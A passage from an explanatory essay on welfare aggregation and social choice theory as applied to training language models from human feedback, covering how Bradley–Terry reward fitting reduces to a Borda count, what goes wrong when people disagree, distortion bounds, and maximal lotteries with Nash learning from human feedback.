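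*Rational Bargaining* (2026) tries to remove the intuition that a coin toss is fairer instead. If people care only about final outcomes, and randomising has a cost and so isn't just a way of breaking a tie, it is hard to justify paying anything for a toss, since one person ends up with the item either way. But patients usually do care how a hospital reaches its decision, so for them it seems right to include the process in the description of the outcome. A system maximising the sum then needs a record of how each outcome came about, because without one it will never rank a toss above favouring A.

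### Putting people on one scale

To choose the weights, somebody has to judge whether one person gains more than another loses. Some economists reject such interpersonal comparisons. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If every such increase counts equally, happiness has a common unit, and a person who notices finer differences counts for more.

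Developers who have only preference data often use a normalisation instead, which is a formal rule for setting everyone's scale. Equalising ranges gives each person's worst option 0 and her best option 1. Equalising variances makes each person's utilities equally spread out around their average. The two rules can disagree:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum, equal ranges | Sum, equal variances |
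|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.35 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so equalising ranges changes nothing and B wins. To equalise variances, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is about 0.426 for person 1 and 0.5 for person 2. A is then worth about 2.35 to person 1, while B is worth about 0.12 to her and 2 to person 2, so A wins with a total of about 2.35 against 2.12 for B. This happens because person 1 cares about almost nothing except A, and equalising variances gives such concentrated preferences a larger scale.

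Each method's result depends on which options are listed. If we add a copy of A, person 1's utilities become more spread out, and equalising variances then gives B about 2.14 and A about 2.07. B wins because A has a duplicate, which is a serious flaw in a method for comparing a language model's answers. Copies don't change ranges, but extreme options do. If we add an option E that gives person 1 a utility of 0 and person 2 a utility of −1, person 2's scale must then extend down to E, which raises A from 0 to 0.5 for him and leaves B at 1. A wins by 1.5 to 1.05, although nobody would choose E.

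Peitler and Schlag ask when such extra options should matter. They prove that using utilities is not enough to avoid Arrow's problem. No rule can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions for every combination of individual preferences, treat everyone alike, ignore preferences about unavailable options, and keep its ranking of the remaining options unchanged when others are removed. Arrow assumed the last requirement without stating it. Peitler and Schlag weaken each of the last two requirements separately, so that it applies only to comparable options. An option is comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble among the remaining options. E is not comparable, because it is worse for person 2 than anything else.

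Exactly one rule satisfies each weakened demand together with the others, provided there are at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n people. Both rules rescale each person's utilities to the same range and then add them. The first, menu-contingent utilitarianism, measures the range over the available options, and the second, setting-contingent utilitarianism, measures it over all conceivable options. If E is conceivable but unavailable, the first rule selects B and the second selects A.

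The equal weights come from adding, for each person, an option that is best for her and worst for everyone else. Since the rule treats people alike, it must rank these options equally, which is possible only if everyone's weight is the same. The added options are comparable, so removing them does not affect the ranking.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu rule for bargaining and the setting rule for public policy, but warn that a planner who could choose the context freely could justify almost any decision. Their opening example, taken from a paper by David Pearce, shows how the choice of context can change the result. Under option x, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four each get 1,000 toys and the fifth is cured. With only these two options, the menu rule gives each child one point for the option she prefers, which is majority voting,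 and x wins by 4 to 1. The setting rule also includes conceivable options in which one of the other four dies. Compared with dying, losing one toy counts for almost nothing, so y wins. Only the setting rule gives the answer Peitler and Schlag find obvious, but it requires a list of conceivable outcomes, which is hard to produce for a general-purpose AI system.

Money is another common scale, and it also involves weights. In one of their examples, a firm either charges students $20 and adults $35 or charges everyone $30. The single price raises total consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers' willingness to pay exceeds what they pay, from $71,250 to $82,500. If utilities are instead measured on scales with equal ranges, the single price lowers students' utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the separate prices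 then give the higher total.

### Maximin and the product

Even on an agreed scale, one can reject the sum because it ignores how utility is distributed. John Rawls defended maximin, which selects the option whose worst-off person is best off. Nash welfare, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. With invented gains for two people, the three rules choose three different options:

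| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | **11** | 1 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | **18** |
| R | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

The sum requires a common unit for people's gains, but maximin only requires a judgment of who is worse off. The product requires neither, since multiplying person 1's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it does require a zero point for each person. If we measure person 2's gains from a starting point three units lower, they become 4, 6 and 7, the products become 40, 36 and 28, and P wins.

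Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing a society without knowing which place in it they would have. Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of every place, so they would maximise average utility, which is 5.5 for P, 4.5 for Q and 4 for R. Rawls thought they would use maximin, choosing the society whose worst place is best. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that Harsanyi's approach treats people equally beforehand but doesn't prevent extreme inequality afterwards, while maximin guards against extreme deprivation. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) argues that the sum fits when people know the probabilities and the minimum fits when they know nothing about them. People choosing a society in the abstract can reasonably disagree about which of these describes their situation. The main drawback of maximin is that it would choose R over an option that gives one person 1,000 and the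 other 3.9.

Harsanyi's theorem implies that maximin and the product must each violate one of his assumptions. If the hospital applies them to expected utilities, the coin toss gives each patient 0.5, so it scores 0.5 on maximin and 0.25 on the product. Giving the kidney to A scores 0 on both. Both rules therefore rank the toss higher, as Diamond did, and violate independence. If the hospital instead scores each final outcome and averages the scores, it satisfies independence but violates the Pareto condition. The toss then scores 0 on both rules, because one patient always ends up with nothing. A treatment that gives both patients 0.4 for certain scores higher, although both would prefer the toss.

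### When people believe different things

Harsanyi's theorem needs probabilities that everyone accepts, but *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* argues that these are often unavailable in real situations. People then have to rely on their own estimates, which differ.

Suppose a hospital can give two patients a new form of dialysis, worth 0.6 to each, or run a tissue test and give its only kidney to the better match. The kidney is worth 1 to the patient who gets it, and the other patient gets 0. Each patient believes he has an 80% chance of being the better match, so each expects 0.8 from the test and prefers it to dialysis. By the Pareto condition, the hospital should run the test. But the test yields a total of 1 whoever gets the kidney, while dialysis yields 1.2. The patients agree only because each thinks he is likely to be the better match, and they can't both be right.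 The economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity.

Mongin also proved in the 1990s that when people's beliefs differ, combining the Pareto condition with expected utility for society leads to dictatorship. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, traces the result back to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979). The result requires that, for each person, some outcomes matter only to her.

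Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 70% and her neighbour thinks it is 40%. Consider bets on rain that affect only Alice. Her neighbour is indifferent between them, so if Alice has a positive weight, society must rank them as she does, which means putting the chance of rain at 70%. Likewise, if her neighbour has a positive weight, bets that affect only him require society to put the chance at 40%. Society can have only one probability for rain, so one of them must have a weight of zero.

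One might hope that vaguer beliefs would leave room for both. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proved in 2016 that they can, if each person has a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only when every probability in the range supports it. Everyone can then have a positive weight as long as all the ranges overlap. Nakamura lets plausibility vary by degrees. A person assigns each probability distribution p a number c(p), which is 0 for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. She ranks option f at least as high as g if, for every p,

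expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p.

Nakamura proves that everyone can have a positive weight only if some probability distribution is most plausible for all of them. If Alice's single most plausible chance of rain is 70% and her neighbour's is 69%, one of them must get zero weight, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible as their own.

Such a small disagreement seems a poor reason to ignore somebody, which suggests the Pareto condition is too strong here. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that it should apply only to gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Social utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the social probability is a weighted average of individual probabilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes similar averaging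 in models where people have sets of probabilities. For the two patients, equal weights put A's chance of being the better match at 50%, and dialysis scores higher, at 1.2 to 1. Averaging does not settle how to handle new evidence, which may require changing the weights over time.

The hospital would then be refusing something both patients asked for. That seems justified, because at least one of them is mistaken about the test and dialysis is better for them in total. But an AI system would need information about their beliefs as well as their preferences to make this judgment, because their choices alone would show only that they asked for the same thing.

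## What does preference training compute when people disagree?

Developers of language models usually know less about people than the hospital did. They have only records of which of two responses somebody preferred, not people's utilities or beliefs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on these records. When people disagree, the training resolves the disagreement in some way, even if the developer hasn't thought about how.

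### From comparisons to a trained model

In the standard procedure, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, a developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions. For each prompt, a person sees two responses and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward function r to these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model in which the chance that someone prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference between their scores:

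P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Each recorded choice adds a loss of log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is about 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. The developer looks for the reward function with the smallest total loss. If A and B are the only responses and 60% of people prefer A, the best fit gives A a lead of about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6.

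In the last stage, the developer adjusts the language model's policy π to maximise

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, π₀. The KL divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker. If nothing else limits the policy, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)).

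Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often. With A's lead of 0.41, the trained model produces A 60% of the time if β is 1, which matches the vote. It produces A 88% of the time if β is 5, and 98% if β is 10. Strong optimisation can therefore turn a modest majority into near-unanimous output, and the 40% who prefer B almost never get it. Halpern and colleagues discuss this narrowing as preference collapse.

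### Noise or disagreement?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes people are interchangeable. If 60% choose A, it treats their choices as noisy readings of a single underlying score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes sense when everyone is estimating the same truth, but not when people differ in their values or priorities. The assumption fits two people checking a sum, but probably not two people judging how blunt an assistant should be.

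Halpern and colleagues cite several works on how judgments of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures, including PRISM, a dataset of individual feedback on language models that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. More recent figures indicate how common disagreement is, though not whether it follows cultural lines. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) analysed data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups deliberate. The data contain 2,710 elections in which five people ranked four AI-written statements. The paper's error rates imply that all five people agreed on only about a quarter of the pairs of statements, excluding pairs the researchers dropped to break majority cycles. If people had chosen at random, all five would have agreed on about 6% of pairs, so the participants had a good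 deal in common even though they were rarely unanimous.

### The fitted ranking is a Borda count

With enough data and no restrictions on the scores, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. The proof takes a few lines. Take one prompt and a finite set of responses, and suppose that people compare every pair equally often. Let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. A small increase in r(y) changes the loss from the comparison with z in proportion to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z). At the minimum these changes cancel out, so for every response y,

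sum of p(y, z) over all other responses z = sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all other responses z

The left side, divided by the number of other responses, is the average share of people who prefer y to another response. This is y's Borda count on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding ½ to both sides of the equation counts y as tied with itself. The right side then becomes a sum over all the responses, so it is the same increasing function of r(y) for every y. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

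Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the result for RLHF.

Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A:

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
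| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to each of the other options. The fitted rewards imply that 42% of people prefer A to B, but the actual figure is 60%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colours and red wins, although three of them rank blue first.

Choosing B is defensible because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and mention the standard criticism that this rewards blandness.

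The role of C is harder to defend. If the developer drops C, A wins by 60 to 40, so the fit violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Even if C stays, the result depends on how often C is sampled as the rival. Against a rival that is either A or B, A's share of the vote is 10 percentage points higher than B's (counting a response against itself as a tie). Against C, A's share is 40 points lower than B's. A therefore scores higher than B only if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled rivals. Nobody ranks C first, and how often it appears depends on the language model that generates the responses.

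Many developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. In the example, A then wins both of its comparisons, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. (The fit now needs a penalty on large rewards, because unanimous labels would otherwise push the rewards apart without limit.) Ranking options by the number of majority comparisons they win is called the Copeland rule. It ignores the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

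*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result showing that the fit respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, as in ordinary RLHF. However, the "majority" on each pair is then just that evaluator. In the example, whoever labels A against B has a 40% chance of belonging to the overall minority.

### Votes do not reveal welfare

A developer might hope that fitted rewards at least indicate how much people benefit on average. Suppose response y is better than response z by 5 units of reward for 10% of people, and worse by 0.22 units for the other 90%. If everyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the first group picks y 99.3% of the time and the second group 44.5% of the time. The expected vote for y is

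0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.445 ≈ 0.50

The vote would also be even in a second population where everyone is indifferent. But the average gain from y is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3 in the first population and 0 in the second. In a third population, where 10% lose 5 and 90% gain 0.22, the vote is again even and the average gain is about −0.3. So no method that uses only the share of votes can determine whether y makes people better or worse off on average.

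Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the error can be arbitrarily large, even with two people, two responses and unlimited data. This is because σ flattens out for large differences in preference. Suppose one person prefers y by 10 units and the other prefers z by about 1.39. Together they choose y 60% of the time. If the first person's preference grows to 100 units, y still gets 60% of the choices, because she was already choosing it almost every time. But the average gain from y rises from about 4.3 to 49.3. Since the vote is 60% in both cases, an algorithm gives the same estimate for both pairs of people, and that estimate will be far off for at least one of them.

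These calculations also assume that rewards measure welfare. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 5 units means only that someone makes the same choice 99.3% of the time, and people can be that consistent about trivial matters, such as spelling. Treating consistency as strength of preference puts everyone on one scale, much as Edgeworth's proposal to count noticeable increases in happiness does. Anyone who doubts his proposal has reason to doubt this scale too, even if a developer could recover everyone's rewards exactly.

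Asking each person more questions can separate division from indifference. If everyone in the first population judged the same pair twice, with independent noise, about 55% would give the same answer both times, against 50% if everyone were indifferent. This doesn't separate the first population from the third, where the figure is also 55%. Halpern and colleagues report that in some models that assume more about how people's preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

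### Near-copies change the result

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with, so adding duplicates can change the winner. Suppose a developer samples ten responses, of which nine are versions of A or B and one is C. A then scores higher than B. If the developer adds two paraphrases of C, C's share rises from 10% to 25% and B overtakes A, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

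Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if a near-copy of an existing response gets nearly the same reward as the original, and adding it barely changes the rewards of other responses. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense. In one example, they had GPT-4o mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original answers, the standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies, it gave descriptions of art the highest average reward.

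Their fix weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In their example, three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added at (0.9, 1), it gets a weight of about 0.395 and the original's weight drops to 0.025. Together the two weigh 0.42, slightly more than the original did alone, and the other two weights fall only slightly. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if each person's rewards for similar responses are similar. In the Paris experiment, adding the copies hardly changed the weighted rewards.

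Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice, because it used simulated annotators and answers that fell neatly into three topics. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but a newly generated response may appear in only one. Someone also has to choose how to measure the distance between two texts. In the example with A, B and C, the influence of C would then depend on how much of the space lies closest to it, which, like the number of paraphrases, isn't a fact about people's preferences.

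### When a reward model overrules everyone

An unrestricted fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers y to z, then y does at least as well as z against every other response and beats z directly, so its Borda score is higher. But a real reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged, so its scores can't be set independently. It calculates them all from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. Ge and colleagues prove that this linear version can violate unanimity.

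A small example adapted from their construction shows how. Each response has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the reward is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Two thirds of people rank responses by x₁ + x₂, and the other third rank them by −x₁.

| Response | Features (x₁, x₂) | Score for two thirds | Score for one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
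| D | (−0.01, 0.011) | 0.001 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the Bradley–Terry fit, with θ₁ ≈ 0.33 and θ₂ ≈ 0.21, ranks C above D. Ranking D above C would require θ₂ to be at least about nine tenths of θ₁, which would worsen the fit to the other five pairs. People disagree about all five, and the features in each pair differ by at least 1, whereas those of C and D differ by only about 0.015. The loss therefore depends far more on the disputed pairs than on the unanimous one. The mistake matters little if C and D are near-copies, but texts with similar features can still differ in an important way.

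The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and every other loss function that meets mild conditions, mainly convexity. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but say that correcting it leaves the theorem intact. Majority labels don't solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues also prove that any linear rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each comparison must sometimes violate unanimity.

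Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A more flexible model may fail only on longer lists of responses, but a language model can always generate more responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but haven't proved, that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models.

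Large groups of raters are seldom unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the voters can also be a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide the comparisons. A violation of unanimity then means that a response can earn a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more harmful.

Ge and colleagues' repair, called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top instead of minimising a loss. It tries responses in order of how many majority contests they win, and places one only if some linear reward function can put it there without reversing a unanimous preference. The resulting ranking is guaranteed to respect unanimity, and to match the majority's ranking if one exists and a linear reward function can express it. This guarantee requires every person's ranking to come from a linear reward function.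 Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without that assumption, the method may be unable to fill even the first place.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data instead. They represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, and each voter by the weights she puts on those features. If the differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, a linear reward fitted to them satisfies unanimity, provided at least two voters have different weights. With such data, a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ (the vector of fitted weights) and its angle to her weights, and shrinks as that angle narrows. If θ misranked a pair on which all the voters agree, the developer could tilt it towards the difference they all like, without changing its length, so that its angle to every voter's weights narrowed.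 That would reduce the loss, so θ could not have been the best fit.

The guarantee even covers pairs that nobody has compared, but it applies to an idealised dataset. A developer can rescale differences to equal length, but covering every direction evenly may require collecting new comparisons. If the directions are covered evenly but the lengths differ, the fit can still go against majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that going against a majority is always a flaw, since following the majority on every pair can let a group with 51% of the votes determine the whole ranking.

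Nasipuri and colleagues use people's comparisons as given. They first add a separate correction to each response's linear reward, and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. A new response has no correction, so its reward comes only from the linear part. They therefore also penalize comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. They tested the method on samples of 500 elections from the Habermas Machine data. An ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences, while their method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. The Borda ranking itself may explain some of the reversed majority preferences, but it can't explain the reversed unanimous ones, so restricted reward models do overrule everyone on real data, though rarely. These rates are for the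 comparisons used in fitting, so they don't show how well either method would rank new statements.

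## Which rules handle disagreement better?

The Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. No method can infer from vote shares alone how much people benefit, but methods differ in how badly they can go wrong.

### How much welfare can a method lose?

In voting theory, distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it receives votes instead of utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply this measure to preference training. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a training method produces from unlimited data. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations. A distortion of 5 means some population could get only a fifth of the welfare it might have had.

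They assume that each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses according to her own Bradley–Terry model. She prefers y to z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where η measures how reliably her choices follow her utilities. If y gives her 0.1 more utility than z, she picks y about 52% of the time when η is 1 and 73% of the time when η is 10.

When each person makes only one comparison, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 10 and there are many responses. For 4.8% of people, response A has a utility of 1 and every other response has 0. For the other 95.2%, A has a utility of 0 and every other response has 0.01. The small group almost always picks A and the large group picks it about 47.5% of the time, so A gets half the votes against each other response. Every other pair also splits evenly, so a method can find A only by luck, even though A's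 average utility is 0.048, about five times that of any other response.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

This limit is about 1.08 when η is 1 and 5 when η is 10, and it approaches η/2 as η grows. It rises because more reliable choices carry less information about strength of preference.

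The Borda rule, which RLHF amounts to when the policy is unconstrained, has a larger distortion. For large η, its distortion is at least about η. It is never more than the square of the limit above, and that square is 25 when η is 10.

RLHF can do far worse when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model. Take three responses and let η be 10 again:

| Response | Utility for 4,999 people in 5,000 | Utility for the remaining person | Average utility |
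|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve C, with A and B each making up 1 in 50,000 of the sampled responses. Both lose to C almost every time, but B loses slightly less often because one person in 5,000 loves it, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, the trained model will produce B instead of A, even though B is 500 times worse on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with η. Their construction requires comparisons from a very different source than the starting model, and they leave open how badly RLHF can do when the sources match.

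All these results assume the same η for everyone, so they again treat consistency of choice as a common scale of utility.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery achieves the smallest distortion possible with this kind of data. The margin M(x, y) is the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery assigns a probability to each option, and it is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a two-player game with M as the payoff, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

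At the hospital, A beats B by 30 percentage points (65 to 35), B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. If a, b and c are the three patients' probabilities, the lottery must satisfy

- against A: 20c − 30b ≥ 0
- against B: 30a − 50c ≥ 0
- against C: 50b − 20a ≥ 0

Together with a + b + c = 1, these conditions have exactly one solution, in which all three hold with equality. It gives A a chance of 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3. Each patient's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. Oddly, this makes C more likely than B to get the kidney, although 75% of citizens prefer B to C. C has the better chance because C beats A, the most likely winner.

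The proof of the distortion bound is short. Let L = ¼ be the steepest slope of σ, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η be its average slope between 0 and η. For every person,

chance of preferring y to z − ½ ≤ η(L × u(y) − ℓ × u(z))

We now draw y from the maximal lottery and z from the policy with the highest average utility, and average over people. The left side is at least zero because no lottery beats the maximal one. So L times the maximal lottery's welfare is at least ℓ times the best possible welfare. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, a limit that no method can improve on.

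A rule with a better worst case can still give a worse result for some populations. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the earlier example, where 60% rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A, A wins and the 40% get their last choice. If the 60% only slightly prefer A to B but choose without noise, the Borda winner, B, could easily have the higher average utility.

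Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. The developer trains a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another. The language model, or policy, is then scored against other policies by the predicted chance that people prefer its response. Training seeks the policy that scores highest against its strongest opponent, usually by having the language model compete with versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF approximates a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues show that NLHF keeps its distortion guarantee when the policy must stay near the starting model, provided the policy it is compared with must stay equally near. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however similar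 they are.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) also gives an argument for maximal lotteries, based on two consistency conditions. Population consistency is a slightly weaker form of reinforcement, applied to lotteries instead of single options. Composition consistency concerns variants of an option. Suppose patient B could have the operation on Monday or Tuesday, and every citizen ranks these two options next to each other. Adding the second date must not change A's or C's chance, and B's chance must be split between the dates in the same proportions as in a vote on the dates alone. With the maximal lottery, A keeps 0.5, C keeps 0.3, and the date that most citizens prefer gets the full 0.2.

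No deterministic rule satisfies both conditions, and maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule that does, given some mild technical assumptions. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly drawn citizen, fails composition consistency because that citizen's view about the date matters only if she ranks B first.

Randomising also removes the earlier clash between reinforcement and majority rule. In that example, a group of three citizens chose A, a group of six was tied in a cycle, and the merged group had B as its Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery picks A for the three and gives each patient a one-third chance for the six. Since the two groups choose different lotteries, the merged group can choose B without violating population consistency.

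The original proof described a population only by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to electorates with a finite number of voters. This version still needs an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is finite, other rules can meet the conditions too, though the lotteries they choose are approximately maximal.

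### Should chance settle contested values?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that randomising represents cyclic preferences better than any single answer. When three responses form a perfectly balanced cycle, accidents in training may lead RLHF to give one a slightly higher reward, and the model then favours that response. An assistant that answers the same question thousands of times can instead give each response a third of the time, so every group gets its favourite answer in some conversations.

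*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) used simulated elections to compare majority-based methods with methods that use chance to give groups proportional influence. On one measure of total welfare, the majority-based methods lost more as voters' views spread out, and their clearest advantage was mostly in populations with similar views. However, simulations can't show whether people would accept a random decision.

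Chance is hardest to justify in rules meant to prevent harm. If an assistant grants a dangerous request 30% of the time, someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of succeeding. A developer would do better to choose one rule and apply it every time, even if the choice between rules is partly arbitrary. A lottery is easier to defend at the hospital, where the decision happens once and each patient has a claim. Even there, a patient who loses to C may reasonably ask why C had any chance.

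### What richer questions reveal

Many people care about how benefits are distributed as well as about the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of utilities, favours the first. A developer who wants to take distribution into account has to know which preferences the same person tends to hold, and can't learn that from one comparison per person.

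Suppose responses differ only in length and formality. In one town, half the people like long, formal answers and the other half like short, casual ones. In a second town, half like long, casual answers and the other half like short, formal ones. Everyone cares equally about both features. Whichever two responses we compare, the votes split evenly in both towns. But a long, formal answer pleases half of the first town and annoys the other half, while everyone in the second town finds it middling. An egalitarian developer would therefore use it only in the second town. Two questions per person are enough to tell the towns apart, because people who prefer long answers also prefer formal ones in the first town and casual ones in the second.

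*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves a general version of this for a model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total welfare, but not to measure how people's weights vary together. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, as is one comparison in which the person also indicates how strongly she prefers her choice. The result about total welfare doesn't contradict the distortion limit, because Gölz and colleagues allow any utilities, while the linear model lets answers about some responses inform estimates about others.

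Without such structure, asking each person the same question repeatedly helps less. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeats, two populations can give identically distributed answers but rank two responses in opposite orders by average utility. If p is a person's chance of picking response y over the other, d answers from each person reveal the population averages of p, p² and so on up to the dth power. The difference between the person's utilities for the two responses is log(p/(1 − p))/η, and for any fixed d, those averages don't determine the population average of this logarithm.

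Asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal correlations in their tastes that pairwise choices miss. Suppose A, B and C are equally popular and every pair splits evenly. If B is a paraphrase of A, so that people who like one also like the other, about half the people will pick C. If tastes for the three are unrelated, only a third will. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't reveal these correlations when utilities follow a normal distribution. Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three choices reveal them almost completely under suitable conditions.

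Better data also needs a rule that can use it. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with two or more comparisons per person, their limit still applies to any method that gives an option no more than an equal share of the probability when that option loses every majority vote. Borda and maximal lotteries both have this property. In the example where 4.8% of people love A, a slight change to the numbers makes A lose every vote even though it still has by far the highest average utility. A developer who asks more questions to raise welfare must therefore be willing to override majorities.

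People can also hold egalitarian values themselves that may not show up in their answers. In an example from *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a system allocates two goods one at a time, each to one of two recipients. Someone who wants each recipient to get one good has no reason to favour either recipient when asked about a single good. To detect her view, a developer would have to ask about both allocations together.

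### Keeping several reward functions

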